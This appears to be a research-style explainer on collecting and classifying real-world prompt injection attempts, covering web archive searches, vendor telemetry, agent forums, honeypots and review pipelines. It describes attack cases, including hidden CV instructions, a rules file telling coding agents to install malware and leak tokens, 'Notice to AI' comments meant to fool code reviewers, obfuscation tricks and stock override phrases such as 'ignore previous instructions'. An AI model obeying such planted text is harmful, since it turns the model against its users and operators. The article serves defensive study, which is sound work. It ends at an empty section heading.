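# Prompt injection in the wild: collecting, recording and sharing observations of real attacks on AI systems

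## What is prompt injection, and what counts as a field observation of it?

Prompt injection is text that causes an AI system to follow instructions its user or operator did not give or intend. It can affect any application built on a large language model, such as chatbots, AI search tools and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating a browser, an email account or a command line). An attacker who gets such text into the system's input can change what the system writes and, if it has tools, what it does.

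Security researchers have demonstrated prompt injection attacks since 2022. More recently, they have begun collecting attempts that other people leave on live websites, in software packages and in the traffic of working systems. Each attempt found this way is a field observation. Identifying them takes some care, because much of the text that looks like an attack is an explanation of one.

### Why injection is possible

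The developer of an application writes instructions for the model, such as to summarise a page, and the software joins them to the material the model has to work on, such as the user's question, a web page or an email. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, each represented by a number. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls the sequence "undifferentiated". The model uses it to compute a likely next token, then another. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that at this level there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token.

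Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, a carelessly written program pastes them into a query, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine never treats a value as a command. The software developer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in September 2022, hoped for a similar remedy. By April 2023 he had added a note to *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) saying that such a remedy looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models of the time. David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely and advises developers to limit the damage by restricting what the system can do after it has read untrusted text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous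 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

Developers try to mark the boundary with tags that label each part of a chat model's input by role (system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, or tool output). The model should treat a web page that arrives as tool output as information, not as instructions to follow. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of text matches these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on those activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening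 in the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Style had more influence than the label. Someone who writes a web page cannot normally set the label, but can write in any style. The same measure also tracked the attack's success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it found the most. Training can reduce success rates considerably, but these results suggest that it does so without enabling the model to reliably identify where a text came from.

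### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison's first example came from Riley Goodside, who had posted it the day before. Goodside instructed GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person using the system types in the injected instructions.

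A case outside the laboratory followed within days. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the US president. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the incident and reproduces Willison's post under it as *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

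In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the system reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker and the user were the same person. An attacker can instead affect somebody else's session by planting text where an application is likely to fetch it, such as a web page or code repository, or by sending it in an email. Greshake and colleagues found that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser would act on instructions on the open page that were invisible to the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the reader to approve the candidate. The recruiter's screening model follows the line as an instruction, even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system.

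Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training. The standard example is a user who asks a chatbot to imitate a late grandmother reciting napalm recipes at bedtime. No third party's text is involved. Willison (2025) wrote in a March 2024 post in *Prompt injection* that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

Many people count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Two widely used threat catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications (2025) and MITRE ATLAS, both do so, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Some attacks also combine the two techniques. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections it confirmed. A chatbot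 operator's log of "prompt injections" may consist largely of jailbreaks, so comparing its totals with a count from web pages reveals little until someone has separated the jailbreaks from the injections.

### Defining a field observation

There is no single standard for what counts as a field observation. A workable definition is a recorded instance of injection text that someone found in live content or in a deployed system's traffic, and that the person reporting it did not create for a test. A lure is the planted text together with the place where it appears, and it stays live as long as an AI system could still encounter it there.

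TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a recent case in which the company Forever Security found a malicious file on a customer's computer. It was the kind of file developers use to give coding agents standing instructions. It contained instructions, disguised as engineering notes, for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The file is a field observation, although the researchers could not establish how it had reached the downloads folder. They then reproduced the attack on two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, but those runs are tests and should be recorded separately.

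The term "injection text" is hard to apply because, taken literally, it means text that causes a system to follow it, and a person who finds a hidden line on a web page seldom knows whether any system has done so. Khodayari and colleagues therefore counted a passage if it functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent, and rejected it if it describes, quotes or explains such an instruction, a distinction philosophers call use versus mention.

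A tutorial that quotes an attack clearly only mentions it, so it does not count as a field observation. Such pages are common enough to outnumber real attacks in the results of a careless search. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and got 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 remained after their checks. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports that most raw matches in the company's own search of the archive were harmless, many of them in research papers, security articles and teaching material.

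People can usually distinguish an instruction from a quoted example of one, but a model may fail to. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a chatbot demo that a developer had built on the documentation of one of Willison's programs. The chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a witty gerbil. The release notes contained a sample command asking for that character. The search step had fetched it as the closest match to the question, and the model followed it as an instruction, although nobody had intended an attack. A survey of web pages should leave out those release notes because their text only illustrates a feature. A log of a deployed system should include a similar incident, marked as accidental, because the log records the effect.

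A researcher's demonstration page left online is harder to classify. In May 2023 Willison showed a public page that somebody had built to turn the Bing sidebar back into "Sydney", a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress. The page hid its instructions in one-pixel type and disguised them with look-alike characters. It used the injection rather than just discussing it, and any visitor with the sidebar open could have triggered it. Although its maker built it as a test, it meets the definition for a stranger who comes across it, so it is sensible to count it and label it "demonstration". Google similarly shows one of the few data-theft attempts it found while noting that it judges this one to be a website author's experiment.

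Attacks from red-team exercises, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems, do not count as field observations when the testers report them. They can still appear in a log read by someone who doesn't know about the exercise and may mistake them for an outsider's work. They would then technically meet the definition, but they should be removed once somebody identifies them as part of an exercise, because they show only what the organisation asked its testers to try.

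Competition entries are excluded for a similar reason, even though the attackers are real people and often very skilled. Willison describes a contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, held for a study of published defences, in which the human attackers got past every defence. But the organisers had chosen the targets and goals and offered the money. If somebody later pastes a winning entry into a live web page, only that copy counts as a field observation.

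The most contested case is a publisher's notice that instructs AI systems not to read or reuse a page. It works, if it works at all, by the same mechanism as every other injection, in that text from outside contains an instruction the system's user did not give. The argument for excluding such notices is that the publisher deceives nobody and that they do much the same job as robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers where they may not go. But defensive text can also be aggressive. Google found a page that tried to draw AI readers to an address that streams text without end. Khodayari and colleagues counted defensive text and labelled it. Of their 15,387 confirmed cases, 4,093 were meant to protect data and 3,096 to expose bots (one injection can carry several labels). This is better than leaving the notices out, which would require guessing the motive before recording the case,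 but it means the total is not a count of attacks.

A single page can also both mention injections and use one. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many malicious injections. A directive above them tells AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands below. Because the quotations are only mentions and the directive is a defensive injection, a careful collector would record that one line and nothing else on the page.

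### What field data add to benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that researchers choose for comparing models or defences. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of injected web content, includes 1,181 pages with attempts to extract a system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found nine such attempts in their whole collection. Detectors need examples of rare attacks, so a benchmark can reasonably include many of them, but its proportions are then a poor guide to what people plant on the web.

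The size of a collection can also mislead. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools, run against one small model on 560 practice tasks. The first tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each set separately, then tested both versions with attack methods that were not used in the training. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 hard tasks against the version trained on the larger set, compared with 11 against the other. The researchers think this is at least partly because such tools find a trick that works and then reword it thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small test, though the pattern recurred in three of the four setups.

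Field collections are also repetitive. In the cases that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 54 templates (wordings reused with small changes) account for 95% of the total. This repetition is informative because it shows what site owners chose to copy, whereas repetition in a tool's output mostly reflects how its makers rewarded the tool.

Field data also show where people put injections and which systems they have in mind. More than half of the confirmed cases sat in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends ahead of a page, which browsers never display. Most of the text was aimed at crawlers and scrapers. Other finds point to narrower targets. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer, and Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites pushing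 AI agents towards cryptocurrency payments. The web is not the only place to look, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a survey of open-source components by Ox Security, which found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 26% of the agent skills it had flagged as suspicious. (A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.)

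Field observations can also show which attacks are not in common use. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. A benchmark could not have shown this, because its designers choose which prompts to include.

But these finds alone do not show that any attack worked. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which text like that in the scam advertisement had fooled a deployed ad checker. The finds also do not show how common injections are on the web as a whole, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Neither Google's survey nor the one by Khodayari and colleagues would include an injection emailed to a single company.

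### Threat intelligence and indicators of compromise

Security teams already routinely learn from one another's attackers through threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods that somebody has gathered, checked and put into a form other defenders can act on. Its sources vary. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on investigations of break-ins at client organisations, observations from Google's Gemini models and the group's own research.

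The smallest piece of information that defenders exchange about an attack is usually an indicator of compromise, a trace of the attack that they can search for. It may be a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Suppose one company publishes a domain that it has found a malicious program contacting. A second company can search its network logs for that domain, and if it finds a match, it knows which machine to examine. Unit 42 ends its article with a section of indicators, and alters the malicious addresses so that nobody follows one by accident.

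The file on the Forever Security customer's machine directed the agent to a particular malicious package, which any defender can search for by name. The wording of an injection is a much poorer indicator. David C notes that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways to get past a filter for known phrases. The phrases that do recur also appear in tutorials on prompt injection. Unlike a file hash, which identifies the same file wherever it appears, a matching sentence may be a lure in one place and a quotation in another. Anyone who shares the wording should therefore also share where it appeared and what purpose it served there.

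## How are injection attempts found and collected?

Some collectors search stored copies of public web pages. Others monitor a place where AI systems take in text, such as a company's review queue or a forum that agents read. Searching stored pages covers far more text, and other researchers can repeat the search. Monitoring finds text that never appears on the public web, but usually only the system's operator can do it. Neither approach has a standard method.

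### Searching an archive of the web

Khodayari and colleagues describe their search in enough detail for others to follow it. They began with the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. Its crawler finds pages through sites it has visited before, site maps and news feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing else links to. To reach some of those servers, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet by IP address (the number that identifies a machine).

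The researchers collected pages from the Common Crawl archive without knowing whether they contained an injection, so they can calculate a rate by dividing the number of finds by the number of pages searched. From the scanning services Censys and Shodan, they retrieved only the 3,346 records that already matched a search phrase. Those records enlarge the collection but cannot be used to estimate how common injections are.

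Fifty programs took the archive's files in turn, and each stopped after 25 million web addresses. In about four weeks they processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a single named site or server), which was roughly half of the month's edition and about 200 tebibytes of data once unpacked. The programs extracted the HTTP headers as well as the pages. Keeping only the page text would have missed 5,408 of the 12,075 cases that the team eventually confirmed in the archive.

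The researchers searched for suspicious pages using fixed phrases rather than a trained classifier, which would have taken too much computing time to run on more than a billion pages. They gathered known wordings from research papers, benchmarks, industry reports, blog posts and public demonstrations. They then picked out recurring structures, such as an order to set aside earlier instructions, an order to take on a new role or a request to hand over text the model is working with, and varied the words in each. An order to set aside earlier instructions, for example, combines a verb (ignore, forget, disregard), a word meaning "earlier" and a noun (instructions, commands, rules). Three choices for each part yield 27 phrases. The finished list had 3,963 phrases.

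The list is broad, but varying the words in this way catches rewordings of familiar attacks and not new kinds of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists four common trigger phrases from a search by the security company Forcepoint. Two are forms of the order to ignore earlier instructions, and two are forms of the condition "if you are a large language model".

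The researchers searched the archive for 3,963 phrases using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds all of them in a single reading instead of one reading per phrase. The program arranges the phrases in a tree, letter by letter, so that phrases with the same beginning share a branch. It then reads each page once, moving along the tree with each letter, and records a match when it reaches the end of a phrase. If the next letter does not continue any phrase on the current branch, the program finds the longest ending of the text it has just read that also begins a phrase, and continues from there in the tree.

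Suppose the list contains "forget past commands" and "past rules", and the page contains "forget past rules". The program follows the first phrase as far as "forget past", finds an r where the phrase has a c, and jumps to the point after "past" in the second phrase without rereading any text. Because it works out all these jumps before the search starts, the search time depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the number of phrases. The matching is exact, however, so one altered letter can prevent a match.

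The search produced 31,206 matches, of which 27,860 came from Common Crawl, 2,805 from Censys and 541 from Shodan.

### Separating attacks from text about attacks

For each match, Khodayari and colleagues saved the phrase, the 1,000 characters around it, its position in the server's response (headers or page) and its carrier, such as an HTML comment or a metadata field. That much text, about a long paragraph, is usually enough to show whether the phrase is an example in a lesson. They then grouped matches with the same phrase, surrounding text, position and carrier. If a site repeats one footer on 500 pages, reviewers have to judge it only once.

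They accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine, reasoning that such phrases are very unlikely to occur there in normal web traffic. For the rest, they read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches look like. These were typically tutorials, example source code, comments in scripts, and documentation. They also labelled as harmless any other matches that shared the HTML tags, URL parameters and page topic of a harmless match in the sample.

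The reviewers sorted the remaining matches by site and topic and opened representative pages in a browser. They prioritized hidden text and text that addressed a language model directly, checking how it looked on the page and what purpose it served. They then read each match that was still undecided.

Two people divided this work. To check consistency, the team had 200 entries from each reviewer's share reviewed a second time, and the reviewers discussed disagreements and doubtful cases until they agreed. Most verdicts therefore rest on one person's reading or on a label carried over from a similar match. Carrying labels over saves much time, but a mistake in the sample spreads to every similar entry. A reviewer could easily miss a real injection this way if it appeared in a code block on a documentation site.

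The table shows how many matches survived. The split between headers and other text follows from the paper's totals.

| Where the match was | Matches | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all matches | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Common Crawl, HTTP headers | 5,408 | 5,408 | 100% (by rule) |
| Common Crawl, everything else | 22,452 | 6,667 | 30% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
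| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |

The 43% for Common Crawl includes header matches, which the team accepted automatically. Reviewers judged only the other 22,452 matches and rejected seven in ten of them. The shares for Censys and Shodan are near-perfect for a similar reason, as about three-quarters of the confirmed cases from those services were also in headers. These high shares therefore do not show that scanning by IP address finds injections more accurately.

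The yield is also lower when counted by host. The phrases appeared on 999 hosts in Common Crawl, of which only 285 had a confirmed injection and the other 714 had only mentions. Real injections often repeat across a site because a header that an operator sets once can go out with every page, whereas a blog may have a single article on prompt injection.

Accepting all header matches is reasonable when the match is a whole phrase, because hardly anyone would write a tutorial in a header. Accepting all matches from a looser search would be much less safe. For *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl for any written for an AI system. She found 7,959 sites with one, most of which pointed AI agents to another file or service. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts. Another 1,709 sites matched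 her AI-related keywords but were not addressing AI, and a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

False positives (matches that turn out not to be injections) are so common partly because of where the search phrases come from. Khodayari and colleagues took theirs from papers, blog posts and demonstrations. Many of those documents are on the web, so a search for the phrases also finds them and the pages that quote them. People who write tutorials also tend to use the standard wordings because their readers need to recognise them, whereas attackers have no such reason to. A tutorial may list a dozen variants on one page, and each counts as a separate match.

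Google handled the same problem in three stages. Its researchers first searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of injections, including commands to ignore instructions and sentences beginning "if you are an AI". They then had Gemini classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it was part of the document's narrative or seemed out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results.

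Gemini had to distinguish actual injection attempts from text that only mentions them, as the two reviewers did for Khodayari and colleagues. A model can read every candidate in context, so nobody has to apply one page's label to another because their HTML is similar. But some of the text may have been written to influence a model, and the model could accept a passage as harmless if it is convincingly disguised. Human review can catch this only if people also check a sample of the candidates the model rejected. Google does not say whether they did. It also doesn't report the number of candidates at each stage, so its yield can't be compared with the 43%.

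Both teams have the same ceiling. Their later stages can remove false positives, but they cannot recover an injection that the phrase search missed.

### What an archive search misses

Common Crawl lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google notes that people have seen prompt injections on social media and is leaving them for a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues add that the missing areas are often those where agents do personal tasks for someone, such as customer support. An archive search therefore gives better coverage of the places that crawlers and scrapers visit than of those where an agent has access to a user's account.

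Searches can also miss injections that aren't in English. Google describes the archive as a collection from the English-speaking web, and Khodayari and colleagues say their phrase list may miss those in other languages. Unit 42 found that the scam advertisement containing instructions for an AI ad reviewer repeated them in several languages, including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. A search for English phrases could find such a page through its English text, but it would miss one written only in Russian.

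The same page used many techniques that defeat exact matching. Its author had put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, reversed the direction of text and split single commands across several HTML elements. Some commands were in Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits, and some were encoded more than once. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. A collector can undo several of these tricks before searching, for instance by deleting invisible characters and decoding anything that looks like Base64. Common Crawl supplies each page as both source code and plain text. The plain text can join up a command that was split across several elements, but it leaves out comments and attributes, where other injections are hidden.

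A script on the page decoded some of the text after a delay, added it out of sight, and drew part of it as an image. An archived copy contains the script but not its output. Finding this kind of injection requires a browser that runs the page and waits, which is slow. Khodayari and colleagues loaded pages in an automated browser and waited 30 seconds for each, but only to check whether a visitor could see text that the phrase search had already found. Their method also misses words inside pictures, although some agents work from screenshots.

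A site can also send different pages to different visitors, which is called cloaking. Its operator might show an injection only to one company's agent and an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Some sites already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. In Andrews's scan, 139 sites sent a header recording the result, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot. If those sites had special pages for AI visitors in general, the archive may well have received them, but it would still miss a page meant for one particular agent. Andrews advises companies to check important sites while identifying themselves as an agent. A collector can also fetch each page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results.

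An archive also records only one moment. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the 4,608 injections they had found in ordinary HTML elements, not headers, comments or metadata, and 1,583 had disappeared. An operator may have removed the text, or the site may have sent different content to an automated browser. The researchers reloaded those pages in a normal browser window and checked them by hand, but the reason for a disappearance remains unclear. Saving a full copy at the first sighting is safer. The researchers could also run the same search on older copies of the pages from the Internet Archive.

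They call their result a lower bound for explicit, text-based injections. That is fair, but the real number could be much higher, because nobody knows how many injections the archive, the phrase list and the focus on text leave out.

### Security companies and software registries

Security companies can see some of what an archive lacks, because their products inspect web pages and network traffic for customers and send back data, called telemetry. Unit 42 drew its cases from this telemetry. One case was in a JavaScript file that a landing page loads, so a collector who looked only at the page's initial HTML would have missed it. The file included a description of a subscription plan that contained instructions for an AI agent to sign the user up.

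Outsiders cannot tell how representative telemetry findings are, because a company's customers are not a random sample of web users and its products detect only what its engineers designed them to detect. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimated how common injections are on the web. Google searched a public archive, so another team can try something similar, but nobody outside Palo Alto Networks can repeat a search of its telemetry. The company's reports are good evidence that a type of attack exists, but they can't reliably show how often it occurs.

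Forcepoint's researchers searched publicly accessible web infrastructure while telemetry flagged pages containing known trigger phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). This resembles the first stage of an archive search, except that the researchers are looking at live pages and can follow up their finds immediately.

Researchers can find more injection attempts by following up on one they have already found. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes how Zscaler began with a site that posed as the home of a Python library and had hidden instructions for agents to pay a licence fee. The researchers linked whoever was behind it to a GitHub account and found 10 repositories there tied to similar malicious websites. Unlike a phrase search, this method doesn't require knowing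 a site's wording in advance. But because the researchers found all 10 repositories through the same account, counting them as independent discoveries would exaggerate how many people are doing this.

Collectors can also look for injection attempts in registries, where developers download packages and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from the package registries npm and PyPI, collections of agent skills, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Registries are convenient because collectors can download the same file that an agent would load.

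Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure under the publisher's control, so nobody else could confirm that the running code matched the published code. The publisher of such a server could change a tool's description after a scan, or send a different description to a particular customer. Cloaked web pages pose the same problem, and the remedy is similar. Somebody has to connect to the server as an agent would and record what comes back.

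### Review pipelines and forums for agents

A company that uses AI to review material from outsiders may find attacks on its own reviewer. Cloudflare lets customers upload small programs, called Workers, that run on its network, and uses language models to help check them for abuse. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that the company's threat team found injections in March 2026 while tracking a surge in scripts that customers used to relay VPN and proxy traffic. During routine analysis, the team flagged a script with thousands of lines of comments in several languages, headed "Notice to AI", meant to persuade an automated reviewer that the code was safe.

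A web survey would not have found these comments, because customers upload the code to Cloudflare and visitors receive only its output. The discovery still depended on luck, since the team was already examining scripts of that type, and on the clumsiness of the attempt, since thousands of repeated lines are hard to overlook.

Cloudflare later inserted similar comments into 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. On average, the models flagged 67.3% of the scripts without the comments, 53.3% when the comments took up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they took up more than a quarter. These were tests rather than field observations, but they suggest that a review pipeline will tend to miss attempts that take up very little of a file. If a company relies on the model's verdict to notice attacks on the model, it is least likely to record the attacks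 that succeed. It can reduce this bias by separately searching the uploaded files for text that addresses an AI, whatever the model concluded.

Forums that agents read are a more open place to collect injection attempts. The Botsters project runs one called The Wire, and a public collection called the Botsters Observatory. Every post and comment goes through two checks. The first uses regular expressions, search patterns that allow some variation in wording, to find known forms such as fake system instructions, role changes and encoded text. The second is a classifier based on the open model Llama 3.1, meant to catch attempts that contain no familiar pattern. When either check flags something, the Observatory records a sanitised copy of the text with the time, a category, a confidence score and the check that flagged it. Anyone can download the records.

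Google also used patterns and a model, but in sequence, so Gemini checked only text that had matched a signature. On The Wire, the classifier checks everything, which is practical because a forum has far less text than the web. Checking everything may catch new wordings, but it is also likely to produce more false positives, since one mistaken check is enough to create a record. The project's description mentions no human review of the flags, although people and agents on a security-minded forum are likely to quote injections while discussing them.

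The Observatory also contains more than 30 test cases that its makers added, modelled on real attacks, and they invite others to contribute new patterns. Anyone using the collection as field data has to remove the test cases. Botsters acknowledges that the dataset is small and that the scanner has blind spots. Even with a perfect scanner, the dataset would show only what people try on one little-known forum whose front page announces that it is studying prompt injection.

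Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write the posts, is much larger. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that requests new posts through the site's API (its interface for other programs) and stores them without posting anything itself. Between late January and mid-April 2026 it gathered 2,615,098 posts. The researchers flagged 9,247 of them as prompt injection because they matched at least one of 11 regular expressions. They advise users to treat such labels as approximate. Some of the patterns are fragments of ordinary programming commands, which agents will also use when they swap technical tips. The 9,247 flagged posts are therefore more like the web survey's 27,860 raw matches than its 12,075 confirmed cases.

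The program also misses the most posts when the network is busiest. It requests 50 posts every two minutes, so it can collect at most 36,000 a day. On a typical day in March and April, the network had about 20,000 new posts, so coverage was probably almost complete. On 9 February it had 371,085, and the researchers estimate that they collected fewer than a tenth of them.

Attackers can post in bursts, which makes their posts easy to miss. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of about 228,000 Moltbook posts, found a campaign in which two accounts imitated hidden system tags to gain votes and followers. The campaign included 1,884 posts, 1,018 of them in a single minute. A program that fetches 50 posts at a time would have caught only a small part of that minute's posts as they appeared. A collector who caught them all could overcount the attack, because more than a thousand near-identical posts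 from two accounts are better described as one attempt. Storing the number of accounts and templates alongside the number of posts helps avoid this.

### Operators' logs and user reports

The operator of an AI agent is in the best position to see what reaches it. A log that keeps the full text of each email, document and tool result records what the agent received, so it includes material in any language, material from behind logins, and pages that a site serves only to that agent. If the agent works from screenshots, the operator can store those too.

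An operator that has stored the material still has to find the injections in it. The methods used for web pages also work here, with the same risk of missing unfamiliar wording, but the operator can also start from the agent's behaviour, which is not possible in an archive search. If an agent that was summarising an invoice suddenly tried to open an unrelated web address, someone can check the text it had just read for an injection, even one with unfamiliar wording. However, such logs are full of private correspondence, so few operators can let outsiders check their finds, and each operator sees only the attempts that reached its own systems.

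Users are a less dependable source because most cannot see an injection in white text or an HTML comment, and they learn of it only if the agent behaves oddly or warns them. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes Manus, an agent that notifies its owner when it detects a malicious instruction in what it reads. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with a hidden prompt, and Manus reported the prompt in its reply. When they disguised code in a form of JavaScript that uses very few different characters, Manus ran the code before warning its owner. The company has since fixed the flaw.

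Salt Labs wrote both emails, so neither is a field observation, but the test shows what user reports would contain. Users can report the attempts their agent flags, but they will rarely report those it follows or ignores without telling them. A warning is also of limited use to a collector unless the user forwards the original message with its hidden parts intact, because a screenshot of the warning leaves out the injection.

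### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a system that exists only to attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots are an established way of collecting ordinary network attacks, but most of those with "LLM" in their description use prompt injections as bait rather than collecting them, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains in a review of earlier work. The defender plants instructions on a fake server, and an AI agent sent to break in may follow them and reveal itself or spoil its own attack.

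Decoys can turn up in other people's surveys. ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes AgentPwn, a research project and honeypot that appeared in Andrews's header scan. Its header contained a message to visiting agents saying that a security check had found problems and suggesting a command to fix them. The command would have downloaded a legitimate scanning tool. Like other demonstrations left online, AgentPwn needs a label that distinguishes it from attacks.

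*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot built to collect attacks and reports what it received. The honeypot imitates 14 AI services, including programs for running open models, the interfaces of commercial model providers and an MCP server. It answers each request with a prepared reply, varying small details, and records what the visitor was trying to do. It doesn't run a real model because that would have been expensive, response times would have varied in ways a visitor could measure, and attackers could have misused the model. The server's operating system also blocks all new outgoing connections, so an attacker cannot use the honeypot to reach anyone else.

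The researchers ran it on one server for eight weeks, from May to July 2026, and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this was routine scanning. Of the addresses, 71% sent only one request, and 64% of all requests asked only for the list of models or the server's front page. They had also prepared fake access keys to see whether anyone would steal and use them, but nobody did. The most interesting find was a set of 601 requests from three addresses that carried a program for stealing cloud passwords and keys. That attack gives a command directly to the software rather than trying to influence a model, so it is not prompt injection.

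Hammouchi and Lenzini list injection payloads among the things their decoy can observe, but they don't count them separately in their summary of the eight weeks. They present the deployment as a check that the system works and draw no conclusions about attackers in general. They also warn anyone who keeps logs that, with the usual network settings for software in containers (isolated packages that hold a program and everything it needs), every visitor appears to come from the same internal address, even though no error message appears and the log looks complete.

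Attackers may also recognise a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI agent for security testing that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. InferD's prepared replies have a similar weakness, because a visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer will soon notice that no model is working out the answer.

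A fake server that only waits for attackers to connect won't collect indirect injections, which sit on web pages or in documents until something reads them. A decoy for these attacks has to read the content itself. It could be an agent that browses the web with no real accounts attached, or a mailbox whose published address appears to belong to an AI assistant. Its operator would keep everything it received and, as in InferD, block any action it tried to take.

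## How should an attempt be classified?

After confirming that a passage is an injection, a collector has to record what kind it is. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes "prompt injection" as a catch-all label for attacks with very different methods and outcomes. Security companies and researchers have published several schemes for distinguishing these attacks. None is a standard, and they can put the same page in quite different classes, mainly because some of their labels combine several properties of an attack.

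### Five separate questions

Unit 42 found a personal website with text that told AI systems to disregard earlier prompts and rate a job candidate as extremely qualified. The site also tried to keep other AI agents out. A collector can describe this find by answering five questions:

- What does the text ask for? A favourable verdict on the candidate and, from other agents, to leave the site alone.
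- Which AI systems does it address? Hiring screeners and scrapers.
- What carries it? An element in the page's HTML.
- How did the author hide it? By making it transparent and placing it off the edge of the screen.
- How does it try to persuade the system? With a direct order to drop earlier instructions.

The answers vary independently. An author could put the same request in a CV, or use the same transparent text for a copyright notice. Different readers also need different answers. The operator of a hiring tool will want to search by request and target, while a developer who plans to strip invisible text before a model reads it needs to know the carrier and the hiding method.

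The question about hiding is ambiguous, because text can be hidden from people or from filters. Unit 42 lists zero-size text, which people can't see, as a way of delivering a prompt, but lists invisible characters and encoding, which defeat keyword filters, as jailbreak methods. Khodayari and colleagues use "jailbreak" only for language that removes a model's restrictions.

Even "visible" needs a definition. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as non-visible if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from web accessibility guidelines. Plenty of ordinary pale grey small print fails that test. They also counted text outside the part of the page shown in the browser window, which can include a footer that a visitor would reach by scrolling. Unit 42, by contrast, labelled two injections in page footers "visible plaintext". Any comparison of how much of each collection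 is hidden therefore depends on these rules.

### Four published schemes

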